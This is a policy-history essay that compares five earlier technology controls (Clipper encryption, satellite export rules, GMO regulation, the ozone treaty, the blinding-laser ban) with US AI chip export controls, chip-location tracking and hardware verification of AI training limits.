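By the early 1990s strong encryption was becoming available for ordinary telephones and computers, and police feared that wiretaps would stop working. In April 1993 the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* announced a "voluntary program" with industry, centred on the Clipper chip, which government engineers had developed for telephones. New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* explains that the chip encrypted calls strongly but relied on key escrow, in which the government would keep a copy of each chip's key so that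 investigators could listen in.

The export controls now acquired a second use, which nobody had designed them for. The government could not force companies to adopt Clipper, but it could offer easier export licences for products with key escrow. Because companies wanted to sell the same product everywhere, a rule about foreign sales also gave officials some influence over what Americans could buy.

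In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, the cryptographer Matt Blaze recalls that critics of key escrow asked why criminals would choose a system that the government had said it could decrypt, how officials would keep the stored keys safe, and why anyone should trust a secret cipher designed by the National Security Agency.

In 1994 Blaze also found a way to stop police from decrypting calls made with the chips. Each chip sent a block of data that allowed investigators to recover the key, and the receiving chip would not work unless the block passed a check. The check used only 16 bits, so about one random block in 65,536 would pass. A user could have a computer try random blocks until one passed, then send that block in place of the real one.

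The government had approved Clipper as a federal standard in February 1994, according to MIT OpenCourseWare (2005), but the digital rights group EFF notes that the proposal was dead by 1996. Officials kept trying other versions. EPIC's *Efforts to Ban Encryption in the 1990s* lists a 1996 Justice Department draft bill for a nationwide system of key recovery. From the end of that year, companies could export somewhat stronger encryption if they promised to build such a system. Congress never required key recovery. In January 2000 the government allowed companies to export most commercial encryption after a single review. Technology's Stories' *Regulating Contested Reality* reports that by then the Clinton administration had also stopped trying to control encryption at home.

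Historians disagree about why key escrow failed. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* lists four proposed reasons: public knowledge of cryptography had advanced, opponents were challenging the rules in court, Congress and the White House disagreed, and companies feared losing foreign sales. It adds that earlier studies do little to assess how much each one mattered. Online shopping needed strong encryption, and foreign firms were ready to supply it, so the government would probably have relaxed the export controls even if nobody had proposed Clipper.

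Clipper affected later proposals for government access by creating organised opponents. In 1997 eleven cryptographers and security experts, including Blaze, published a report on the risks of key recovery. When American officials asked for access again in 2015, largely the same people published a second report. Neither the Obama administration nor the first Trump administration got a law requiring built-in access. Opponents of such proposals still cite Clipper, and Nvidia has compared it with proposals to build controls into AI chips.

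Some of this opposition would have existed without the 1993 Clipper proposal, because a store of keys is a tempting target for attackers. Australia is a rough comparison. It had no similar public fight over a government chip, and in 2018 it passed a law that lets agencies order companies to help them read encrypted messages, but not by building in a "systemic weakness". Australia also has weaker constitutional protection for speech and fewer large technology companies to object, so the comparison does not isolate Clipper's effect.

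### Satellites on the munitions list

The White House relaxed the encryption rules without waiting for Congress. The restrictions on satellite makers were harder to relax because Congress had written them into a statute.

In 1996 the US government moved commercial satellites from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's more flexible list of goods with both civilian and military uses. The same year, a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite failed. *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner, 2020) describes how the American companies Loral and Hughes allegedly helped China find the causes of this failure and an earlier one. Their advice mainly concerned the rockets, which the satellite licences did not cover. Several members of Congress nevertheless blamed the move to Commerce, and the 1998 defence act put satellites back on the munitions list.

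The law was meant to keep missile technology from China, but it covered exports to allies too. It also took away the president's power to change how satellites were classified. The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) notes that satellites and related items became the only goods with civilian uses that a statute required the government to control as weapons.

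A rule about components then created an opportunity for foreign firms. Under the munitions regulations, known as ITAR, a foreign product containing a controlled American part also fell under American control, according to Milbank's *ITAR Reform*. In 2002, the French manufacturer Alcatel Space began marketing "ITAR-free" satellites, which contained no such parts.

The US share of the market fell after 1998, but the size of the fall depends on the measure. The table uses figures from the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007). The last row of the table covers geostationary satellites, which stay above the same point on Earth.

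| US share of | Before the change | 1999–2001 | 2002–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World revenue from making satellites | 63% (1996–1998) | 52% | 42% |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–1998) | 79% | 65% |
| Geostationary ones only | 72% (1994–1998) | 66% | 62% |

The second row starts high partly because American firms had built large groups of low-orbit satellites in the late 1990s. Excluding those satellites, the fall is 10 percentage points instead of 19. Issue Number One cites a trade association's claim of a much larger fall in the American share of sales, from 75% in 1995 to 25% in 2005.

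The laboratory's report also drew on a survey in which 202 companies and business units attributed $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006 to ITAR. The government had refused fewer than 1% of licence applications, so most of the reported loss came from delays. The companies estimated the losses themselves, and they wanted looser rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014) later collected responses from 3,780 organisations, but it also relied on their own accounts of how the controls had affected them.

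Hoffner argues that the controls are blamed too much for the fall in the American share. In the early 2000s, the dot-com boom collapsed and two American operators of satellite networks, Iridium and Globalstar, went bankrupt. Official figures count revenue in the year of launch, often several years after the order. The first ITAR-free satellite flew only in 2005, so such satellites cannot explain the fall up to 2004, although delays and lost orders under the new rules might explain some of it. By 2013, the American share had climbed to 69%, even though satellites were still on the munitions list. The maker of the ITAR-free satellites had stopped offering them by then, and investigators had discovered that its best-selling model contained controlled American parts after all.

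The Space Review gives some evidence on the other side, reporting that Alcatel doubled its market share from around 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004. But ITAR-free marketing took place during only about the last two years of that rise. The controls probably raised American firms' costs and gave their rivals a selling point, but the figures do not show that the controls caused most of the decline.

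Legislators' beliefs may have mattered more for later regulation. Hoffner reports that some congressional staff considered ITAR-free satellites the most compelling argument for reform. In 2012 the Defense and State Departments told Congress that controlling widely available satellites as munitions had "no noticeable benefit to national security". The defence act for 2013 restored the president's power to reclassify them. The Commerce Department published new rules in May 2014, which SatNews' *Satellite Export Controls Now Fundamentally Changed* (2014) described as a basic change for most commercial satellites.

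The reversal was partial. Congress insisted on keeping the embargo on China, and Hoffner thinks this made the rest of the reform politically safe. Falling military budgets and a growing commercial market also gave officials reasons to help the industry.

This looks like self-undermining feedback, because the law imposed losses on an organised group, which then campaigned against it. The law also delayed the correction by preventing the president from reclassifying satellites, as he could other goods. Without that restriction, an administration could have acted as soon as it wanted to, instead of waiting until Congress changed the law about 14 years later.

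The episode has become a political argument. Todd Tiahrt, a former congressman who voted for the 1998 law, cited it in Townhall as a reason to keep new chip controls out of the 2026 defence bill. He presented the harm to American satellite makers as settled fact and did not mention the recovery by 2013.

### Genetic engineering and the choice of a trigger

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some of them were worried enough about this recombinant DNA to propose a pause in certain experiments. About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that work could resume under precautions matched to the risk. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into guidelines that required safer laboratories for riskier experiments and prohibited a few experiments.

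The guidelines covered only research that the institutes funded, and in the next two years Congress considered more than a dozen bills to extend controls to everyone, including industry, but passed none of them. Scientists could argue that a working system already existed, so the guidelines may have made a statute less likely. But new evidence also suggested that the experiments were less dangerous than feared, which could have stopped the bills even without the guidelines. The institutes began to relax their rules in 1978.

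When companies wanted to grow engineered crops outdoors, governments had to choose what would trigger regulation. The United States decided in 1986 to rely mostly on existing laws for foods, pesticides and plant pests, and to judge the product and its risks. The European Community chose the technique as its trigger in 1990, so any genetically modified organism needed a specific assessment and approval before release.

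The 1976 guidelines did not determine this outcome, which suggests that the same first measure can lead to different kinds of regulation. They also applied to a technique, and several European governments had adapted them, yet the United States moved away from regulating the technique while Europe continued to do so. American officials wanted to help a new industry, while some European countries had strong environmental movements and were already writing special laws.

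Europe's 1990 choice had more lasting consequences. The 2001 directive that replaced the 1990 one also defined genetically modified organisms by how people made them, but exempted older methods that cause random mutations with chemicals or radiation. Gene editing, which changes DNA at a chosen point, became common only later, and in 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption did not cover it. A plant with one edited letter of DNA therefore needed full approval, even though plants with thousands of random mutations from radiation were exempt.

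In the United States, the Department of Agriculture said in 2016 that a gene-edited mushroom that resists browning did not need its review, because the mushroom contained no DNA from plant pests. The American approach depended partly on how a crop was made, so even a harmless crop could need review if its makers had used a plant pest's DNA to engineer it. The department issued a rule in 2020 to exempt more plants, but a federal court struck it down in December 2024.

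In 2026 the EU relaxed its rules for some plants made with new genomic techniques. The Council, which represents member governments, adopted the regulation in April, and WAM's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants* (2026) reports that the European Parliament followed on 17 June. Plants in the first category, NGT-1, have a limited number and type of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once officials have verified this, the law treats them like conventional plants. NGT-2 plants have more complex changes and stay under the old rules. According to Calea Europeană's *Noi tehnici genomice*, the new system should apply from mid-2028.

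The Parliament describes this as regulating plants by their characteristics instead of by how they were bred. The breeding method still matters, though, because only breeders who use the new techniques have to get a plant verified. Parliament also insisted that plants engineered to tolerate herbicides cannot be NGT-1, even though conventional breeding can produce the same trait. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* adds that organic farmers may not use even NGT-1 plants.

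Negotiations took more than eight years, according to ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026). Under the 2001 directive, strict rules applied unless governments agreed to change them, so opponents of reform only had to prevent an agreement. England inherited the same directive when Britain left the EU. The British Parliament passed a looser law for England in March 2023, and it took effect for plants in November 2025. This comparison suggests that the number of governments and institutions that had to agree caused much of the EU's delay.

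Without a technique-based trigger, the EU would probably have had strict rules for modified crops anyway, because public opposition was intense in the late 1990s. But gene-edited plants would not have automatically fallen under those rules years before legislators debated them. This is perhaps the most useful of the five cases for anyone defining a fast-changing technology.

### The ozone treaty and the gases that replaced CFCs

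The Montreal Protocol of 1987 aimed to protect the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light, by limiting chemicals such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans. It first required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Governments agreed in 1990 to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 moved the deadline up to 1996.

The treaty made some of these steps easy. Governments can speed up cuts to a listed chemical with a two-thirds vote that binds even those who voted against. Adding a new chemical is harder, because each country has to ratify the change. Scientists also established soon after the signing that chlorine from CFCs was causing the ozone hole over Antarctica. This stronger evidence would have pushed governments towards deeper cuts under almost any treaty, so the voting rule does not fully explain them.

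Manufacturers replaced many of the old chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage ozone. But many HFCs are greenhouse gases with hundreds or thousands of times the warming effect of the same weight of carbon dioxide. The Indian Express' *The Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026) reports that Micronesia and Mauritius proposed adding HFCs to the ozone treaty in 2009. Governments agreed to this in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016 and set binding schedules for reducing HFCs, with later dates for developing countries. Full compliance could prevent about 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100.

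The Montreal Protocol contributed to its own Kigali Amendment in several ways. Its ban on CFCs helped create the problem by producing much of the demand for HFCs, which the amendment limits. The protocol also supplied an institution that governments trusted. Since 1991 its Multilateral Fund has paid for poorer countries to convert factories and train technicians. In Mint's *Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026), Durwood Zaelke, who heads an institute that campaigns for fast cuts in such gases, also credits the protocol's binding schedules with giving manufacturers a reason to invest in substitutes. By 2016 some large American chemical companies had replacements for HFCs to sell, and they lobbied for the amendment.

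Governments still argued for seven years. India, China and several Gulf states initially objected that HFCs were a climate problem and belonged in the UN climate negotiations. The venue mattered because the climate treaties then demanded much less of developing countries. In 2013, the United States and China reached an understanding that helped overcome the objection.

Some limits on HFCs would have existed without the ozone treaty. The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, already included HFCs in rich countries' emissions targets, and the EU had its own rules, but neither committed nearly every country to reduce HFCs on a fixed schedule. By November 2026, 176 of the ozone treaty's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. Governments probably could not have achieved this so quickly if they had first needed to build a new treaty and fund, so the ozone treaty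 likely had a large effect on how likely the HFC rules were and what form they took.

Further steps are not automatic. In November 2026, campaign groups asked governments to act on other threats to the ozone layer, such as nitrous oxide (KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment*). KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) cites a campaign group's estimate that the fund would need at least $1.23 billion for 2027–2029. Governments agreed on $695 million, down from $965 million for the previous three years, and nearly half of the new total is money carried over.

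### The ban on blinding lasers

Governments have extended the ozone treaty several times. But the ban on laser weapons designed to blind people has not yet led to another ban, even though campaigners have long cited the laser ban as a model.

*New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) is an insider's history by a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross. Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue in 1986, when most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. France later asked for a conference to review the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, mainly because of public anger about landmines, and Sweden pressed until the agenda also allowed for new weapons. In Kingdon's terms, the landmine problem opened a policy window that advocates of controls on blinding lasers then used.

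In January 1995 the United States was the only country at the preparatory talks to oppose a new protocol on blinding laser weapons. Human Rights Watch then published details of American laser programmes, members of Congress wrote to the Pentagon, and a Chinese company advertised a portable laser that could injure an enemy's eyes. The Pentagon reversed its position on 1 September, and governments adopted the ban on 13 October. SIPRI notes that they had not yet finished their main task, which was to revise the landmine rules.

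The ban on blinding lasers took effect on 30 July 1998. According to a Red Cross statement reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998), it was the first time since 1868 that governments had outlawed a weapon before anyone used it on a battlefield.

Governments deliberately kept the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons narrow. The Red Cross had proposed the sentence "Blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited", which would have covered any future weapon. Several countries would accept only a ban on a specified type of laser, and armies kept the lasers they use to measure distance and aim weapons, even if these sometimes blind people by accident. A general principle might have been easier to apply to later weapons, but a ban that broad would probably not have won enough support in 1995.

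When governments began to discuss autonomous weapons under the same convention in 2013, campaigners pointed to the laser ban. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014) argued in a memo that both kinds of weapon offended the public conscience and could start an arms race. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* urged governments to ban weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control, and to do it before armies deployed them.

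The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof disagreed in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015), which drew on two historical studies to list twelve conditions that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed. For example, the weapon is ineffective or replaceable, armies do not yet rely on it, the ban is clear and narrow, and others can detect violations. Crootof thought that only one of the twelve, pressure from campaigners, clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. Armies could give up blinding lasers with little loss because other lasers did similar jobs. Autonomous weapons can react faster than any human, and governments do not agree on which existing weapons count as autonomous.

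Events since then mostly support Crootof. An expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. In November the convention's review conference gave governments two more years to "elaborate" an agreement, but did not commit them to binding rules (Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026)). Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*), and the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement. The UN secretary-general had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026.

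A binding protocol remains possible. The new mandate lets the expert group recommend one, and 163 states had supported negotiations at the UN General Assembly in October, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

So far the laser ban seems to have influenced the form of the campaign's proposal more than its chance of success. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) calls for a new protocol to the same convention, which is how governments banned the lasers. That forum works by consensus, so a few military powers can weaken or block an agreement. Campaigners against landmines met the same obstacle in the 1990s, and sympathetic governments left the forum and signed a separate treaty in 1997, without the largest military powers. The laser precedent may even have slowed campaigners down if it encouraged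 them to stay in the convention longer, but they would probably have started there anyway because it is the main UN forum for such weapons.

### The five cases compared

| First measure | What came later | Main mechanism | Probable effect of the first measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US encryption export controls, then Clipper (1993) | Looser export rules by 2000; no law requiring built-in access | Clipper created organised opponents | Some reduction in the chance of access laws; little effect on the end of export controls |
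| Satellites on the munitions list (1998) | Partial reversal in 2013–2014 | Losses to industry; a statute that only Congress could change | A campaign for reversal, and a delay in achieving it |
| EU technique-based rules for engineered organisms (1990) | Gene editing covered by default; partial exemption in 2026 | A broad definition that was hard to amend | Large effect on form and timing |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Limits on HFCs agreed in 2016 | Substitutes caused a new problem; a fund and schedules were ready | Large effect on both chance and form |
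| Blinding laser ban (1995) | No ban on autonomous weapons by December 2026 | Campaigners cited it as a precedent | Some effect on form; little visible effect on chance |

Memorable cases are a biased sample because people write histories of controls that led to a fight, a reversal or a famous treaty, and seldom of rules that took effect and changed nothing else. Suppose 10 out of 100 controls had important effects on later rules, and historians wrote about all 10 but only 5 of the other 90. Two-thirds of the published cases would then show an important effect, although only one in ten controls had one.

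Even the laser ban, which has not spread, is well known partly because campaigners keep citing it. The five cases show that a first control can lead to extension, reversal or neither, but not how often each happens. An advocate could easily pick one of them to argue that controls always grow or always backfire.

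## What further measures did controls on AI chip exports lead to?

Within four years, the United States has both expanded its controls on AI chip exports, as happened with the ozone treaty, and rolled them back, as happened with the satellite rules.

| Date | Step | China's access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on advanced chips and the tools to make them | Tighter |
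| October 2023 | Wider definition of a controlled chip; more countries covered | Tighter |
| January 2025 | "Diffusion" rule requiring licences almost worldwide | Tighter on paper, but withdrawn in May 2025 |
| August and December 2025 | Sales to China in return for a share of the revenue | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licensing of some advanced chips | Looser |
| November 2026 | Rule on renting chips in overseas data centres | Tighter |
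| December 2026 | Three chip bills approved for the annual defence package | Tighter, if Congress passes it |

### Closing the gaps in the first rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gave a military purpose for the controls. It said China was using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. It also asked the public whether "a broader or different scope of control is warranted", so officials were already considering further steps.

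The 2022 definition covered chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia soon avoided the controls legally by selling China the A800 and H800, which had slower connections and so fell outside the definition.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) reported that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The bureau dropped the connection test and used two other measures instead:

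total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area in square millimetres

Nvidia's A100, for example, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its total is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The strictest controls applied to data-centre chips with a total of at least 4,800, or with a total of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

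The density test was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips. Suppose a chip has a total of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimetres, which gives it a density of about 6.7. It needs a licence because of its density, even though its total is below 4,800. Without the density test, a buyer could have bought three of these chips with no licence and had a combined total of 6,000.

Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. The chip's total processing performance was 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which a second tier of controls began for chips with its performance density. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20 too.

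The 2023 rule also responded to evasion by buyers. The bureau cited reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. It extended the licence requirement to many more countries, though it expected to approve most applications for countries not under a US arms embargo. It also gave suppliers five new warning signs to look for in customers.

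This is good evidence that evasion created demand for enforcement, because the bureau gave evasion as its reason. The first rule also made the second easier to write. The bureau already had a licensing staff and a category of controlled chips, and it had received 43 public comments on the 2022 rules. Some commenters had pointed out that a chip's performance could be calculated in several ways, and the bureau rewrote the calculation.

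The 2022 rule clearly affected the form of the 2023 rule, but its effect on the overall strictness of US controls is less certain. If the government had waited until 2023 to act, the same concern about China might have led it to adopt a broad definition at once.

### A worldwide rule and its withdrawal

The Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule in January 2025, during its last week in office. The rule divided countries into three groups, with few limits for close allies, caps on chips for most others and a near-ban for rivals such as China.

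The rule reused the existing chip categories but also extended controls to AI model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without paying to train it. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* describes a new category for the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule exempted models whose weights were already public.

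The Bureau of Industry and Security gave companies 120 days to comply with most of the rule. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. The bureau's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave as its two main reasons the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with dozens of countries the rule had placed in the second group.

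These complaints look like self-undermining feedback, because a control aimed at China had grown to burden friendly governments and exporters who had little to do with China. But the new administration was also withdrawing many of its predecessor's AI policies, so it might have dropped a narrower rule too.

On the day it withdrew January's AI Diffusion Rule, the bureau issued guidance on smuggling tactics, the use of American chips to train Chinese models, and the legal risks of using certain Huawei chips. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* concludes that companies now had more checking to do.

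### How a security rule became something to bargain over

Officials who decide whether to grant export licences can ask for money in return. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licences. In December, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, for a 25% share.

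A January 2026 rule put the new policy into effect, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to roughly the H200's level. The rule required exporters to have the chips tested in the United States and capped their shipments to China based on their American sales. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government charged the 25% as an import tariff when chips entered the United States on their way to China.

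The deals gave the government a financial reason, unrelated to security, to approve sales. At 25%, a billion dollars of sales would bring the government $250 million. The deals also made it harder to argue that the chips were too dangerous to sell.

Chinese buyers also gave feedback on the conditions. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* reports a House committee's summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer. The Commerce Department sent Nvidia its proposed conditions in early 2026, Nvidia asked Alibaba and ByteDance for comments, and the lawyer passed on the Chinese companies' position in a call with US agencies. It is unclear whether the department changed anything in response. It is odd for a rule against a rival's military to reflect comments from that rival's companies, although agencies often consult the companies they regulate.

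There was also a security argument for selling chips to China. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* notes Nvidia's warning that excluding it from China would give Huawei a protected home market where it could improve its chips. If that is right, looser controls could delay China's independence from American suppliers. But this argument doesn't explain why the government needed a share of the revenue.

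The 2022 controls made these deals possible by requiring licences, which the government could then sell. The deals later became a reason for Congress to reduce the president's discretion.

### Chips that never enter China

A Chinese company can use a restricted chip without importing it by renting time on one in a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore. An export control covers the shipment of the chip to the data centre, but does not clearly cover customers' use of it over the internet.

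The bureau had noticed this problem by 2023, when it asked cloud companies how they could identify customers training powerful models and what further rules might be needed. Lau and colleagues report that on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on overseas rental. Eastland describes it as a first step towards keeping Chinese companies away from clusters large enough to train advanced models.

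Evasion again led to further controls, because a ban on buying chips makes renting them more attractive. The idea also predated the Nvidia scandal by three years, although the department acted less than three weeks after the scandal broke. The department may need Congress to support its legal authority. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that even Nvidia now backs legislation that would formally authorise the restrictions.

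### Three bills with support from both parties

Each of the three bills in the defence package deals with a different weakness in the earlier controls.

The AI OVERWATCH Act is mainly a response to the president's discretion over chip exports. It would block sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation after the H200. Eastland reports that the ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a draft that would make it permanent. According to The Business Times, the bill would treat advanced chips more like weapons by letting Congress block export licences. It also covers remote access.

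The Chip Security Act is a chip-tracking bill written in response to smuggling. The version in the package would also allow inventory monitoring instead of location tracking.

The United States cannot control the whole chip supply chain alone, and the MATCH Act is a response to this. The 2022 rule restricted American chipmaking tools, but companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan also make tools that China needs. Under the bill, officials would first negotiate with allies and then apply US controls to foreign companies' sales. Late in negotiations over the bill, lawmakers softened a ban on servicing restricted tools already in China so that companies could ask for permission to service them. American toolmakers have a commercial interest in the bill because they lose sales if foreign competitors can sell China tools that they cannot.

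Framing these bills as security measures helped them attract supporters who agree on little else. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who often criticises large companies, backs all three. Jim Banks, a conservative Republican, championed the measure that became the AI OVERWATCH Act. The House's Republican speaker and Democratic leader both supported adding chip restrictions to the defence bill. The vote on the defence bill itself was much more partisan. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its version in July by 219 votes to 206, with only six Democrats in favour.

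But treating chip exports as a security issue does not determine whether controls tighten or loosen. In 2025 the administration loosened them while promising to keep the best technology from America's adversaries. The security framing made chip sales a legitimate subject for national security committees and the defence bill, where supporters of tighter controls could use security arguments.

Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, approved the three bills on 3 December 2026. He was the last leader whose approval they needed. By 5 December neither chamber had voted on the final package. The president could veto it, but a Brookings researcher quoted in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) thinks he would have to sign because he wants the military funding.

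### How to check where a chip is

Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) lists three methods that the Chip Security Act, as drafted, would allow: inspecting data centres, having companies declare where their chips are, and exchanging signals with the chips, which is the only method that requires the chips to do anything.

A signal check relies on the fact that no message can travel faster than light. It works roughly as follows:

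1. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the random number prevents anyone from reusing an old reply.
3. The server measures how long the reply took.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond that a signal takes to reach it and return. If a server in Singapore checks a chip that should be in a nearby Malaysian data centre, a reply within 2 milliseconds puts the chip within 200 kilometres. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 1,900 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 19 milliseconds.

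Slow networks can only make a chip seem further away than it is. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one may just mean the connection is bad. A chip that is switched off or disconnected will not reply, which gives inspectors a reason to visit but does not prove smuggling. The method fails if someone extracts the secret key, because a computer in Malaysia could then answer for a chip in China. It also cannot show who is using a chip, so it would not detect a Chinese company renting one in Malaysia.

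Nvidia already has software of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence, which uses reports from servers and the delay in their communications to assess whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use it. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026).

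This weakened one of the industry's main objections. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia had privately told him it could meet them. Foster has an interest in saying so, and Nvidia put nothing in writing, but the company's announcement supports his account. The announcement may also help Nvidia argue that a law is unnecessary, since customers have to use the software anyway.

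### What a limit on AI training would need

Some researchers want governments to be able to verify limits on AI training, such as a treaty ban on training runs above a certain size. Their proposals would use some of the same hardware, because an inspector has to know which chip a report came from and be confident that nobody has tampered with the chip. A secret key in a protected part of the chip, together with software that the chip's owner cannot secretly alter, helps with both.

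Yonadav Shavit set out one such scheme in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a record of the weights they were working on. The developer would keep enough information about the training run to prove how it had produced those weights. Inspectors would track the supply of chips so that nobody could secretly collect enough for a large run. Location checks would help inspectors track chips but do little for the other two parts of the scheme.

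| Function | Does a location check provide it? | Why a training limit needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the chip | Yes | To know which chips' reports to trust |
| Counting calculations | No | To measure the size of a run |
| Telling training from other work | No | To leave ordinary use of AI models alone |
| Linking chips in the same run | No | To stop developers splitting a run into small parts |
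| Finding untracked chips | Only partly | To detect secret data centres |
| Slowing or stopping a chip | No | Only if the hardware itself enforces the limit |

An inspector would also have to check these things without learning a company's secrets. If two rival governments relied on the system, both would have to trust the hardware, and China is unlikely to trust software that Nvidia runs for American auditors. The Chip Security Act would cover only exported chips, so a limit on American developers would need a separate law to cover data centres in the United States.

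The government considered hardware limits well before the chip-tracking bill. In the 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for ideas on chips that could train small models but not very large ones. In its example, up to 256 AI chips could communicate quickly with each other but could exchange no more than one gigabyte a second with anything outside the group.

Such a limit would make large training runs very slow. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Sending that much data between groups would take 140 seconds at one gigabyte a second, compared with about a quarter of a second at 600. If a training run needed 100,000 such exchanges, the groups would spend about 160 days sending data. Developers could reduce the delay by compressing the data or exchanging it less often, so the limit would weaken as those methods improved.

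The bureau presented this as a possible exemption that would let manufacturers export limited chips without the usual licence. The government had made a similar offer in the 1990s for encryption products with key escrow.

### Is chip tracking another Clipper?

Nvidia has argued against controls built into its products. In an August 2025 company blog post, its chief security officer, David Reber, cited the Clipper chip as a precedent and argued that a hidden way to access or disable a chip would be a permanent weakness for hackers to exploit.

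The commercial part of this argument has some support. Days before the post appeared, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained "back doors", and mentioned American proposals to track chips. Foreign customers who suspect that the US government can control a chip have a reason to buy one made elsewhere, much as some satellite buyers wanted products without American parts.

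Supporters of the Chip Security Act correctly reply that the bill would not require a kill switch. A location check shows which chip responded and roughly where it is. Unlike the Clipper chip, it does not let anyone read private data, and it cannot turn the chip off. A company could also comply through inspections or inventory checks, without adding any function to the chip.

Stricter measures could still follow. The 2025 Senate version of the bill would also require officials to study further mechanisms, including ways to verify what chips were computing and to change how illegally acquired chips worked. The study would not oblige anyone to build a kill switch, but the department that writes the rules would have to consider the idea. A tracking law would also make a stricter one easier to introduce, because officials would already have staff and a register of chips, and companies would be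 used to reporting.

Whether officials would take the next step and add a kill switch depends on who wanted one. Nvidia, its customers and many security experts would have strong reasons to oppose it, and some supporters of tracking might join them. Clipper led to organised opposition rather than a series of stricter controls. Congress could make a kill switch less likely by stating in the law that it does not authorise any function for disabling chips remotely. A later Congress could reverse this, but the department could not add such a function on its own.

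### Was it the scandal?

The scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, could instead explain Congress's tougher position in late 2026. On 29 October, *The New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials believed Alice Huang, a former executive at the Singapore company Megaspeed, was a Chinese intelligence asset who had a close relationship with him. Megaspeed had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Jensen Huang admitted an affair, resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later after pressure from Trump. Alice Huang has not been charged with spying, China denies the allegation, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

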